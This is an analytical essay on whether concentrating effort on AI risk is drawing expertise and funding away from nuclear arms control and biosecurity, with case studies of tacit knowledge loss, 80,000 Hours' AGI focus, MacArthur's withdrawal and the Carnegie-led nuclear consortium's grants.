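Most objections to concentration call for more work outside AI, but in a 2025 essay MacAskill argued for more variety within it. He urged effective altruists to work on making the transition to a society with AGI go well, and to look beyond preventing AI takeover and biological risk. His subjects include the risk of a small group using AI to seize power, AI's effect on how people reason and debate, the character developers should give AI systems, whether those systems deserve moral consideration, and who should govern space.

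His reasoning is the same as in the marginal-value example. He thinks these problems are together at least as important as technical alignment and biological risk, and that hardly anyone works on them. AI safety, by contrast, had fellowships to train newcomers, and technical researchers could start on around $1 million a year, including shares, at some employers. A person who joined one of the neglected areas would therefore usually contribute more than an additional safety researcher. He suggested that about 15 per cent of effective altruists might work mainly outside the movement's established causes at first, with the share later rising to 30 per cent or more.

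MacAskill acknowledges that the neglected areas have few organisations that could employ newcomers, so for a while most people should do something else and be ready to switch. He also acknowledges that the argument will seem weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover very likely, because then little matters except preventing it.

His proposal gives specialists in other risks only partial support. He wanted work on biological risk, global health and animal welfare to continue, and some of his topics require knowledge outside computer science. Preventing a coup, for example, takes people who understand armies and constitutions. But his essay contains no argument for funding warhead tracking, so a nuclear specialist who wants that money would have to argue from the size of the risk and her field's small budget.

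## What the other fields know, and how an AI framing could lose it

The nuclear specialist also has an argument that does not depend on budgets. If her colleagues leave for AI, some of their knowledge will go with them, and a later grant may not restore it quickly. Opponents of concentration base their reply on this, saying that much specialist knowledge survives only while people practise it, and that institutions could lose it without noticing if they treat every risk as a question about AI.

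### What specialists know

Arms-control inspectors have to judge what they see on another country's bases. Under New START, American inspectors could visit a Russian missile base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads, which Russian officers covered to hide the design. Written procedures couldn't anticipate every case, so an inspector might have to decide whether an unusual cover was an attempt to cheat or just new equipment, and how to record a disagreement so that diplomats could settle it calmly. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them, so inspectors have had no practice on real inspections for more than six years.

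Crisis diplomacy can depend on knowing a particular person. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy doubted that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would remove his missiles from Cuba without a deal over American missiles in Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a recent ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well, thought he would accept a promise not to invade Cuba, because he could then claim to have saved Cuba. Kennedy made that offer, along with a secret assurance about the missiles in Turkey, and Khrushchev accepted. The secret assurance makes it hard to tell how much Thompson's advice mattered, but few others in the room could have given it with any confidence.

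Health workers fighting an epidemic need to know how local people will react to control measures. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the bodies of victims were highly infectious, and some families hid their dead from burial teams that took bodies away without a ceremony. Anthropologists and religious leaders helped design burials at which relatives could pray and watch from a safe distance. A computer model could have shown that funerals were spreading the virus, but someone still had to find out which changes families would accept.

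Experienced laboratory workers notice problems that written protocols leave out. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of a faint haze around the hood that keeps samples sterile, a sign that its filter is failing. A beginner who missed it might spend weeks wondering why the cultures kept dying.

### How a field can lose a skill

Much of this knowledge is tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the ability to build nuclear weapons could die out through the loss of such knowledge, even though the basic physics is public.

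The Edinburgh researchers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The version of their study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) says designers used computer programs of up to a million lines that still left out important physics. Designers considered a prediction within 25 per cent of a bomb's measured power pretty good. They filled the gaps with judgement, and one who tried to write it all down in a classified textbook gave up. A recruit with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years beside senior colleagues to become useful, and perhaps ten to master the work. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and production stopped for two generations or so, a later government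 would have to reinvent the bomb.

The Soviet Union came close to testing this when a spy, Klaus Fuchs, gave it a detailed description of the first American bomb. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The delay overstates the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The interviews may overstate it too, because some of the designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a crude bomb might need much less judgement.

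The United States has already lost and relearned one skill of this kind. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more of a secret material called Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make it. Production problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year. In answers on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, NNSA said that many experienced staff had retired after it closed the original plant, but that it had since solved the problems and the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

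Biological weapons programmes had similar trouble. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concludes that a lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making such weapons. She gives examples in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. The Soviet Union staffed one institute with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Another Soviet site received a sample of an anthrax weapon and 400 pages of instructions, but failed for two years to produce it. The weapon's designers then came to help in person. Production took three more years, and the result differed from the original.

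A team can also know more than its members do separately. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to keep working at their old institutes so that they would not go to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Ouagrham-Gormley at first shared the instinct behind this policy, but later concluded that where expertise belonged to teams, the grants had helped preserve the shared ability to make a weapon. By the same reasoning, if half of a verification team left for AI work, each person might remember her own part, but the group might no longer be able to carry out an inspection.

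Losing tacit knowledge may be welcome when it is knowledge of how to build weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of this knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Verification specialists would still be needed after the bomb designers were gone, to check that nobody was relearning the skill.

Other researchers think such accounts make the barrier look too high. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that counting on the need for tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, though living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals. The Belfer Center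 also expects language models to substitute for some knowledge that once took decades to acquire. If so, the need for expertise will become a less reliable barrier to bioterrorism, and outbreak specialists will have more to do.

### What this does to estimates of AI's effect

Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe each stage, from obtaining the bacteria to spreading them. At every stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. A survey of such people's first impressions would therefore give a different estimate of AI's effect from one that covered the work stage by stage.

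She also argues that the danger of a tool depends on who uses it. Libya bought equipment for enriching uranium and left it in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it. When a drug-design company reported that its AI system had generated tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, she pointed out that nobody had made them or shown that anyone could.

Suppose 1,000 people want to make a dangerous pathogen. Ten already can, 30 lack only written information, and 960 lack laboratory skill. A chatbot that supplies only information raises the number of capable people from 10 to 40, a fourfold increase. A forecaster who thinks information is all anyone lacks would expect a hundredfold increase. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from what the 960 are missing, and people who have trained novices are the ones to ask about that. Both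 advocates and opponents of concentration need the answer, because premise 1 depends on it.

### Money that goes to proposals about AI

Yudkowsky once worried that scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant to safe AI. A vaccine researcher has the same temptation if funders prefer projects on AI-designed viruses, and a colleague who studies ordinary influenza may not get funded.

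The clearest example so far of one subject crowding out others comes from effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill, who wanted more resources for AI safety, wrote that he feared it would "end up eating EA". He thought the movement would still be useful if AI progress slowed, if AI attracted so much attention that it was no longer neglected, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong. AI safety could crowd out other causes without anyone intending it, because organisers of a local group can easily count how many members become AI safety researchers but have no good way to count how many think carefully about which problems matter.

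Since then, *The soul of EA is in trouble* has described a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now identify only with AI safety, though this is one observer's impression. MacAskill also observed that global health, animal welfare and, to some extent, pandemic preparedness had movements outside effective altruism, whereas AI safety had developed largely inside it. An arms-control institute with a long history and several donors is probably harder to absorb than a student group. None of this shows that a funder rejected a better nuclear or biological proposal because it did not mention AI.

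Attention to AI has also helped measures that specialists had wanted for years. The US government had issued only voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA before President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a screening requirement. From October 2024, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, federally funded researchers had to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Concern about AI also gave specialists access to officials. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House in 2023 with a box of test tubes. They held ingredients that could in principle start a pandemic, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A briefing on DNA suppliers alone would probably have attracted less interest.

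### Threats that AI companies can test

A company can easily test whether its chatbot explains how to grow a virus, but it is much harder to test whether a foreign government would use the answer. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, argue that this has made the companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. State programmes and organised groups get much less attention. Companies also learn little about chemical weapons such as sarin from tests about viruses, because these weapons take entirely different steps to make.

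Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their complaint with some sympathy but thinks the alarm is exaggerated. He uses a list of five steps to a biological weapon that the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg drew up in 2005, from obtaining the right strain to dispersing the product. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle steps, but says warnings about AI usually leave out the first and last, which are big obstacles. He would rather have intelligence agencies find the people who want such weapons than have regulators write rules for AI data centres. He also asks how much a government should spend on this remote danger when a natural pandemic is much more likely.

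Mauroni's objection is strongest for a germ such as anthrax, which an attacker has to spread over every victim, whereas a contagious virus spreads by itself. Someone who can order DNA may also be able to build a virus without obtaining a strain. The laboratory trial of novices imitated this route with a harmless virus. His typical attacker, an angry loner with a high-school education, is also easier to dismiss than the trained scientists whom Anthropic said it had blocked in 2026. But his question about spending is still a good one, and testing an AI model cannot answer it.

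The companies' tests now rely heavily on people from the older fields. Biologists design the laboratory tasks, and teams of experts work with new models on difficult problems, so the threat models already extend beyond the lone beginner. Specialists are also joining the wider discussion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out of a June 2025 roundtable of experts on AI, biology and technology policy. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting at which more than 100 experts discussed biological and nuclear weapons.

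Such jobs keep only some of a field's knowledge in use. A virologist who grades a chatbot's answers about cell culture still has to remember how cell culture works. But after five years of grading full time, she may be slower at the bench, and she will have trained nobody in lab work.

### Measures with no AI in them

Many useful safeguards work the same way whether or not an attacker uses AI, so they can look irrelevant to a funder interested in AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in an explainer that focusing only on AI may draw effort away from fixing basic gaps in biosecurity. The center says that even people without expertise could already cause biological harm without AI. It recommends safeguards at every stage, including checks on certain materials and better safety training for researchers.

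The best example in CSET's explainer is the American policy on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. At the time, the policy did not properly define which characteristics made an experiment risky, so laboratories found it hard to apply. CSET proposed one standard for all such experiments, with or without AI. A rule that covered only AI-designed viruses would leave a scientist free to make an equally dangerous one by older methods. CSET was warning about what might happen and did not identify a safeguard that anyone had dropped in favour of AI.

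Specialists had overlooked some of their own gaps before AI became prominent. Mauroni quotes Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND, who complains that American policy treats natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as a single problem. Nabi says a federal programme that spends more than $500 million on reading pathogens' genomes is good at finding natural variants but cannot detect a designed sequence unlike anything known. He also says that spending on hospital surveillance and medical stockpiles leaves too little for tracking suspicious purchases of equipment. Ouagrham-Gormley makes almost the opposite complaint, that the United States wasted a lot of money on bioterrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when natural outbreaks were the more likely danger.

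An AI programme could help with the gap that Nabi describes but worsen the one that worries Ouagrham-Gormley. Keeping a field's old budget unchanged is therefore not enough to protect its knowledge. Mauroni rejects Nabi's suggestion that the government consolidate its biodefence work, and prefers specialised programmes with separate aims. If he is right, that is also a reason not to put them all under an AI heading, because each would then compete for money on a question that only some of them address.

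### Programmes that depend on one forecast

A measure that enters the law through AI policy can be put at risk when that policy changes. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and in May a separate order on biological research required officials to revise the DNA-screening rules. The danger from unscreened DNA orders had not changed in those months. A programme justified only by rapid AI progress would be similarly vulnerable if that progress slowed, even if its vaccines and disease surveillance were still useful against natural outbreaks.

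Forecasts have been exaggerated before. Ouagrham-Gormley recalls that when the gene-editing method CRISPR appeared, people expected it to produce designer babies, super-soldiers and new biological weapons. Ten years later, scientists were still learning how it worked.

However, people who ignored forecasts about AI have often been wrong. A former sceptic commenting on *The AI people have been right a lot* once thought it ludicrous that AGI might arrive by 2047, but now believes that the AI safety community was right about the speed of progress and, if anything, too cautious. The commenter adds that whether the community is right about the danger is a separate question. Specialists have also underestimated AI in their own subjects. For example, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters predicted that AI would match virologists on a test years later than it did.

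Outsiders can also correct a field's other habits. American officials and intelligence agencies had said since the 1980s that biological weapons were easy to make, and biosecurity experts repeated it. Ouagrham-Gormley, who had studied tacit knowledge as an economics student, challenged the claim by asking the people who had made such weapons. An AI researcher might see that a warning centre's plans assume software that no longer exists. Both outsiders need insiders to question, so the benefit of an outside view doesn't justify letting the field shrink. Programmes can also protect themselves from a bad forecast by doing work that would be worth funding with or without rapid AI progress.

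### Evidence that expertise has been lost

There is good historical evidence that tacit knowledge exists in these fields, takes years to acquire and can fade when people stop using it, but no comparable evidence that an AI framing has caused such a loss. NNSA lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank after closing a plant, and arms inspectors fell out of practice because of a pandemic and then a political dispute.

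A direct test of whether a field has lost expertise would be to ask a team to repeat something it used to do well. Inspectors could visit a mock weapons site with a hidden violation, and the organisers could compare the result with earlier exercises. Public-health laboratories could time how long they take to identify unlabelled samples. Falling staff numbers are not enough evidence, since a smaller team may still do its job. Counting the people who have done each task for real, and the trainees working beside them, would also help, because a team of excellent inspectors close to retirement might pass every test this year and have no successors in ten years.

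Finding out why a skill had disappeared would be harder. GAO blamed much of the Fogbank delay on management, because NNSA opened its new plant about a year late and did not follow its plan to use a pilot plant. When a newspaper treated the delay as a sign of declining expertise, an analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said the evidence did not support that conclusion. Poor management and lost expertise probably both contributed, because a well-run agency would have had more time to relearn what its retired staff had known.

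Opponents who blame the focus on AI for lost expertise would have to show where the specialists went and what their funders paid for instead. The most persuasive evidence would be a comparison between two similar groups, one whose donors moved their money to AI and one whose donors did not. If only the first lost its trainees and began to fail exercises it used to pass, the change in funding would be the likely cause.

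## What funders and institutes have done with their nuclear and biological programmes

Nobody seems to have made such a comparison, but several funders and institutes have published their decisions about nuclear and biological work. If advocates of concentration are persuading people, we would expect money and staff to be moving to AI. We would also expect nuclear and biological programmes to be shrinking, or funding only projects that mention AI, if opponents are right about the consequences of concentration.

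### How far effective altruists have moved

The shift towards AI has gone furthest among effective altruists. In February 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had more than 25 private conversations at two conferences, mostly with senior managers and researchers who work on catastrophic risk. He summarised them in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd 2024). His impression, given in reply to a comment on the summary, was that over 60 per cent of the movement's resources for catastrophic risk went to AI safety or to issues downstream of AI. He thought even the people working on biological risk were "pretty focused" on where AI meets biology.

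The figure is a guess from conversations, and Todd acknowledged that he had asked more about AI because it interested him most. It also combines general AI work with intersection work, so a virologist who tests chatbots counts the same as an alignment researcher. AI's share can grow without other fields losing people. If 40 people worked on AI and 60 on everything else, and 50 newcomers joined the AI side, AI's share would rise from 40 to 60 per cent. Todd saw that some organisations had moved staff to AI, and that many newcomers had entered the field after AI became prominent.

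He also reported that nuclear security got almost no money from effective altruists and perhaps only $30 million a year from all philanthropists. A reader asked why Open Philanthropy, by far the movement's largest funder, did not double that, since it could easily afford to. Todd replied that AI and biological catastrophes were probably more pressing, and that small grants in an unfamiliar field use up staff time that could go into larger grants elsewhere. The formula r / S for the benefit of the next dollar leaves out staff time, so a small, neglected field may offer the best return on a dollar and still be a poor use of a grant-maker's time. Todd thought nuclear security would suit medium-sized donors willing to specialise.

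### A careers charity makes a bet

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched careers in many other fields. In 2025 it decided to focus its new work on helping the transition to AGI go well, partly because it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety properly and keep up with everything else.

The charity said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, and that this would leave those areas more neglected. Its old articles stay online, though it may promote them less. Its job board still lists jobs unrelated to AI, because a listing takes little staff time, but it sets a higher bar for them. A new article on nuclear policy, by contrast, would take the place of one on AI. The charity still advises people on biosecurity where AI is involved, and it suggested that someone else start a careers service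 covering nuclear weapons and the rest of biosecurity.

This is the clearest example of what opponents of concentration fear, because these fields need new specialists. A student who might have become an arms inspector will now find older articles that slowly go out of date. But she can also hear about the profession from a university or a fellowship, so the loss is probably modest unless many other advisers do the same.

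80,000 Hours said that it was "taking a bet" that might fail, and that it planned to work out which signs would show it was wrong. Until January 2026 it described AGI by 2030 as plausible. It now speaks of AGI within the next decade and thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It has not changed its strategy, which is reasonable after such a small revision. But a later date makes slow projects in other fields somewhat more valuable, so a few more revisions like this one would be a reason to reconsider.

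80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* also stopped listing nuclear weapons as a separate problem and made them part of great-power conflict. The charity did this because nuclear weapons are a major part of the great-power wars that worry it most, a reason unrelated to AI. Ord's treatment of great-power war supports this grouping, but the new heading fits some dangers badly, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The same update put AI-enabled seizures of power near the top of the list. The charity again called its focus on AI a significant bet, and said that if AI stalled, problems such as factory farming or global health might prove more promising. It did not mention nuclear weapons or pandemics in that passage.

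### Why nuclear funding fell

Nuclear philanthropy began to shrink for reasons other than AI. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, was the field's largest private funder and had supported it since the 1980s. *A year of critical work and tough calls* reports that the foundation gave just over $100 million to nuclear work from 2015 to 2020, about $17 million a year. At the end of 2020, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, the foundation decided to stop funding this work.

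The MacArthur Foundation had organised this spending as a "Big Bet", a programme with a deadline. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, it wanted a stronger and more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025, or a negotiated agreement on material for nuclear weapons by 2030. A review found that its grantees had helped keep governments talking to each other, but that neither goal was close. The foundation also had a new president, and the head of its nuclear programme had left for another foundation. It spent its money on climate change and social justice instead.

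AI therefore did not cause this withdrawal. A more likely lesson is that funders who measure success by whether there is a treaty by a certain year will probably be disappointed when relations between governments get worse, which is when open lines of communication matter most. To reduce the harm from its withdrawal, the MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million more on 52 final grants. The evaluators of those grants still concluded that it had ended its programme "at a sensitive moment".

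In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving because its funding base was so small. If Todd's $30 million for 2024 is about right, MacArthur's usual $17 million would have brought the total to $47 million, so its exit alone could explain a fall of more than a third. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, argues that the shift of public and private money to other issues has hollowed out the nuclear profession. This is plausible, but the argument rests on the funding trend, not on a count of specialists who left.

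### What the new nuclear funders chose

In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (since renamed the Andrew Carnegie Foundation) set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the $10.2 million would last two years. That is about $5 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur used to give, and some members might have spent part of it on nuclear work without the consortium.

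James McKeon, who helps run Carnegie's nuclear grants, told Axios that you could call it "a success every single day that a nuclear weapon is not used". He added that the funders wanted to be more specific, but he described success as long-term investment. Funders who think this way are less likely than MacArthur to give up because no treaty was agreed. They may also find it harder to tell whether their grants are working.

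The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers invited proposals on emerging technologies, arms control, public sources of information, training, and crisis management. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) lists AI as one of four examples of emerging technologies, beside space, cyber and quantum technology. The consortium received nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 winners, about one applicant in 40, who share $5.44 million.

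The table groups the 12 grants by subject.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and escalation in a crisis or war | 3 | $1.65 million | None stated |
| Nuclear weapons and conflict in space | 3 | $1.36 million | None stated |
| Dialogue and crisis channels between governments | 2 | $0.63 million | None stated |
| Effects of a nuclear war | 1 | $0.49 million | None stated |
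| Size of China's nuclear programme | 1 | $0.47 million | None stated |
| Simulating escalation and ways to reverse it | 1 | $0.45 million | Uses AI as a tool |
| US–China competition and emerging technologies | 1 | $0.39 million | Probably part of the subject |

No grant's title mentions AI. The University of Pennsylvania's project on US–China competition may well deal with AI. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, will use AI agents to simulate a crisis, but its project is about escalation. At most one grant in 12, with 7 per cent of the money, is about AI's effect on nuclear risk. Projects on space received a quarter of the money. The list of winners does not show whether reviewers rejected many AI proposals or received few.

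Carnegie Corporation of New York also makes nuclear grants outside the consortium. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026), published the day the consortium announced its winners, lists 20 grants. Eight of them, worth about $3 million, were Carnegie's share of the consortium's awards. Of the 12 that Carnegie chose alone, one concerns AI. It gives the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 to run a programme that brings nuclear policy and AI closer together. Others pay for a fellowship for newcomers to the field, unofficial talks between Americans and Russians, and technical research on arms control at Princeton. Grants like these support the training and personal contact that preserve a field's knowledge.

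An earlier round looks more like what opponents fear, because specialists with good ideas on other subjects could not compete. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) reports that seven organisations won money for projects on how new technologies affect nuclear risk. But only one project was expressly about AI. The Arms Control Association and two partners received $500,000 to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. Two other projects were about space.

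Carnegie Corporation of New York had asked how new technologies could reduce the risk of a crisis as well as how they could increase it. Its grantees disagree about how much AI matters, and Carnegie reported that some see too little evidence so far that it has fundamentally changed nuclear strategy. McKeon welcomed the disagreement. Across all three sets of grants, projects expressly about AI received $0.9 million of the $13.9 million total (between 6 and 7 per cent).

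The consortium has since dropped emerging technologies as a separate subject. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), published in April, covers three subjects: escalation and crises, verification and monitoring, and institutions and expertise. It mentions AI once, alongside space and cyber, as an area that could become entangled with a nuclear crisis. Applications closed at the end of May, and the funders expected to announce decisions in late autumn or winter.

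The second call could make it harder to preserve old skills, because the funders warn that they are unlikely to fund general training unless applicants explain how it will reduce nuclear risk. A team that wanted to train arms inspectors would struggle to explain this while no treaty allows inspections, although governments would need the skill as soon as they signed one.

### One funder with two programmes

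Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf, belongs to the consortium and also spends heavily on AI safety. It directed over $50 million to projects of all kinds in 2025. It enlarged its two main teams late that year and entered 2026 with six AI grant-makers and four nuclear ones.

The proportion matches Todd's 60 per cent only by coincidence, since he was guessing at the resources of a whole movement. Longview's staff numbers show that it hired nuclear specialists while it was also hiring for AI, but not how it divides its money.

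Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes three areas of work. The first is the effect of new military technology, including missile defence and weapons in space, with particular attention to the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. The second is the future of arms control now that New START has expired. The third covers subjects such as how to end a nuclear conflict and the consequences of nuclear use. Carl Robichaud, who leads the programme, ran nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade. His co-manager, Matthew Gentzel, has done policy research with OpenAI and worked for the US national commission on AI.

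The separate fund gives nuclear work some protection, because donations to it support nuclear projects even if Longview's AI team believes alignment research would do more good. But Longview also advises donors on where to give, so a change in its views could steer donations away from the nuclear fund.

Small donors have less choice. Longview offers its nuclear fund, like several other private funds, to people who give more than $100,000. Its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. The recipients worked on AI policy in the United States and Europe, talks between the United States and China about AI and arms control, tests of AI systems, and AI's wider effects on society. Their biological work was on how far AI could speed up misuse. Donations to the public fund therefore paid mostly, perhaps entirely, for work on AI.

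### Who asked the questions in the Federation's project

The Federation of American Scientists' project with the Future of Life Institute drew on many more nuclear and biological specialists than any grants committee could. More than 60 participants agreed to be named. They include directors of nuclear policy programmes, the head of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the vice-president for biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as well as people from AI companies and think tanks.

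The specialists did not choose the subject, however. The Federation of American Scientists and the institute set up the project to study how AI affects global security, and all six of its roundtables started from AI. Four dealt with its effects on nuclear command, biosecurity, cyber security and military decisions, one with AGI, and one with the connections between these subjects. Nobody asked nuclear specialists to rank AI against other causes of nuclear war, or asked whether a dollar would do more good if spent on the risks of AI in warning systems than on a successor to New START. The project is therefore poor evidence on whether the specialists should give AI priority.

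They had some influence over the answers, as the cautious findings of the cyber roundtable show. Some participants remained sceptical of claims about AI's abilities, but these sceptics had less influence on the final report. It mostly sets aside the "mirage" view, on the grounds that the questions about global risk are easier to see without it.

The report recommends building government expertise and the ability to check AI companies' claims, as a foundation for five "pillars". In the Federation of American Scientists' summary, these are better testing of AI systems, controls on the models themselves, careful use of AI in high-risk settings, help for defenders over attackers, and resilience when prevention fails. The last pillar covers public-health plans, protection against cyber attack and crisis communication, much of which would be useful without AI. The other pillars are mainly about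 AI, although some of the cyber security work would help defenders even without it.

The Federation hoped its recommendations would hold up however AI develops. It urges policymakers to ask five questions about any proposal, including what evidence would count for or against the risk in question. That question is a sensible safeguard, and it would have been a good one to ask the nuclear specialists about AI.

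The institute paid for the project, but the Federation of American Scientists kept up its other nuclear work, such as tracking the world's arsenals. In its October 2025 grant round, Carnegie gave the Federation and a British partner $500,000 to study how new technologies threaten missiles on trucks and submarines. The institute's project added a subject to the Federation's work, even if it changed how some of its staff think. According to one staff member, the 18-month project ended with a gala for more than 200 guests at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where the Federation gave prizes for work on AI. A report on warhead numbers would probably not have drawn that crowd, so specialists who want officials to listen have a good reason to take on projects like this one.

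### Biological programmes

SecureBio, the non-profit that measured how a chatbot's answers to biological questions varied from day to day, also sequences genetic material in wastewater to look for new pathogens. This work began as a project called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. It would detect a natural virus as readily as one that a terrorist designed with a chatbot, so it would be worth doing even if AI stopped improving.

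80,000 Hours, by contrast, mostly limits its new research on biosecurity careers to the parts that AI affects, though it left some room for exceptions. In 2025 it considered whether to keep publishing on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Because the danger does not depend on AI, the charity had to decide whether it was serious enough to justify taking time from its work on AI.

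The comparison between SecureBio and 80,000 Hours has limits. If SecureBio closed its wastewater project, it would lose trained staff and a series of measurements that nobody could recreate later, whereas 80,000 Hours could hire a writer and catch up on mirror bacteria in a few months. A temporary change of emphasis would therefore do the most harm to programmes that collect data or train people in the laboratory.

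### Control of the agenda and the money

An organisation can study AI without becoming dependent on it. Its dependence has more to do with who chooses its questions, who can withdraw its money, and how much of its work would still be useful if forecasts of rapid AI progress were wrong.

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who controls the money | What would remain useful if AI stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
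| 80,000 Hours' career advice | Its own staff | The charity | Old articles, job listings and general career advice |
| The Federation of American Scientists' project on AI | The Federation and the Future of Life Institute | The institute paid | Advice on resilience, and the contacts between specialists |
| Longview Philanthropy's nuclear fund | Its nuclear team | Longview, for donors who chose the fund | Most work on arms control, dialogue and escalation |
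| The nuclear consortium | The members, who choose among applicants' ideas | Each member controls its own grants | Nearly all of the first round |

AI has not so far absorbed nuclear philanthropy, as opponents warn it will absorb other fields. The consortium and Longview treat AI as one source of nuclear danger among several, and nuclear specialists decide what both of them fund. The warning fits the Federation's project better, because specialists there had to discuss their subject in relation to AI, but only while the project lasted. 80,000 Hours has moved furthest towards AI, though it gives advice and runs no nuclear or biological laboratories that the shift could close.

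Forecasts could also underestimate how quickly AI will raise nuclear risk, in which case a consortium that spends about 7 per cent of its grants on the subject may be spending too little. Without a sound estimate of AI's share of that risk, nobody can tell whether 7 per cent is too low today. But the consortium can change its subjects with each call for proposals, and it has many proposals to choose from. In the first round, Longview counted more than $68 million of promising proposals, over 12 times what the funders awarded. This gives some support to the view that an extra dollar would do a lot in nuclear work, although Longview is trying to raise money for that work.

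The consortium is less vulnerable to one funder leaving than the field was when it relied on MacArthur. According to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, Carnegie coordinates the group, but each funder controls its own decisions, and projects that several members support can receive matching money. At least two funders support 11 of the first 12 grants, so if one member left to focus on AI, the others could carry on with most of them. Carnegie's departure would be harder to absorb, because it supplied about 55 per cent of the first round's money.
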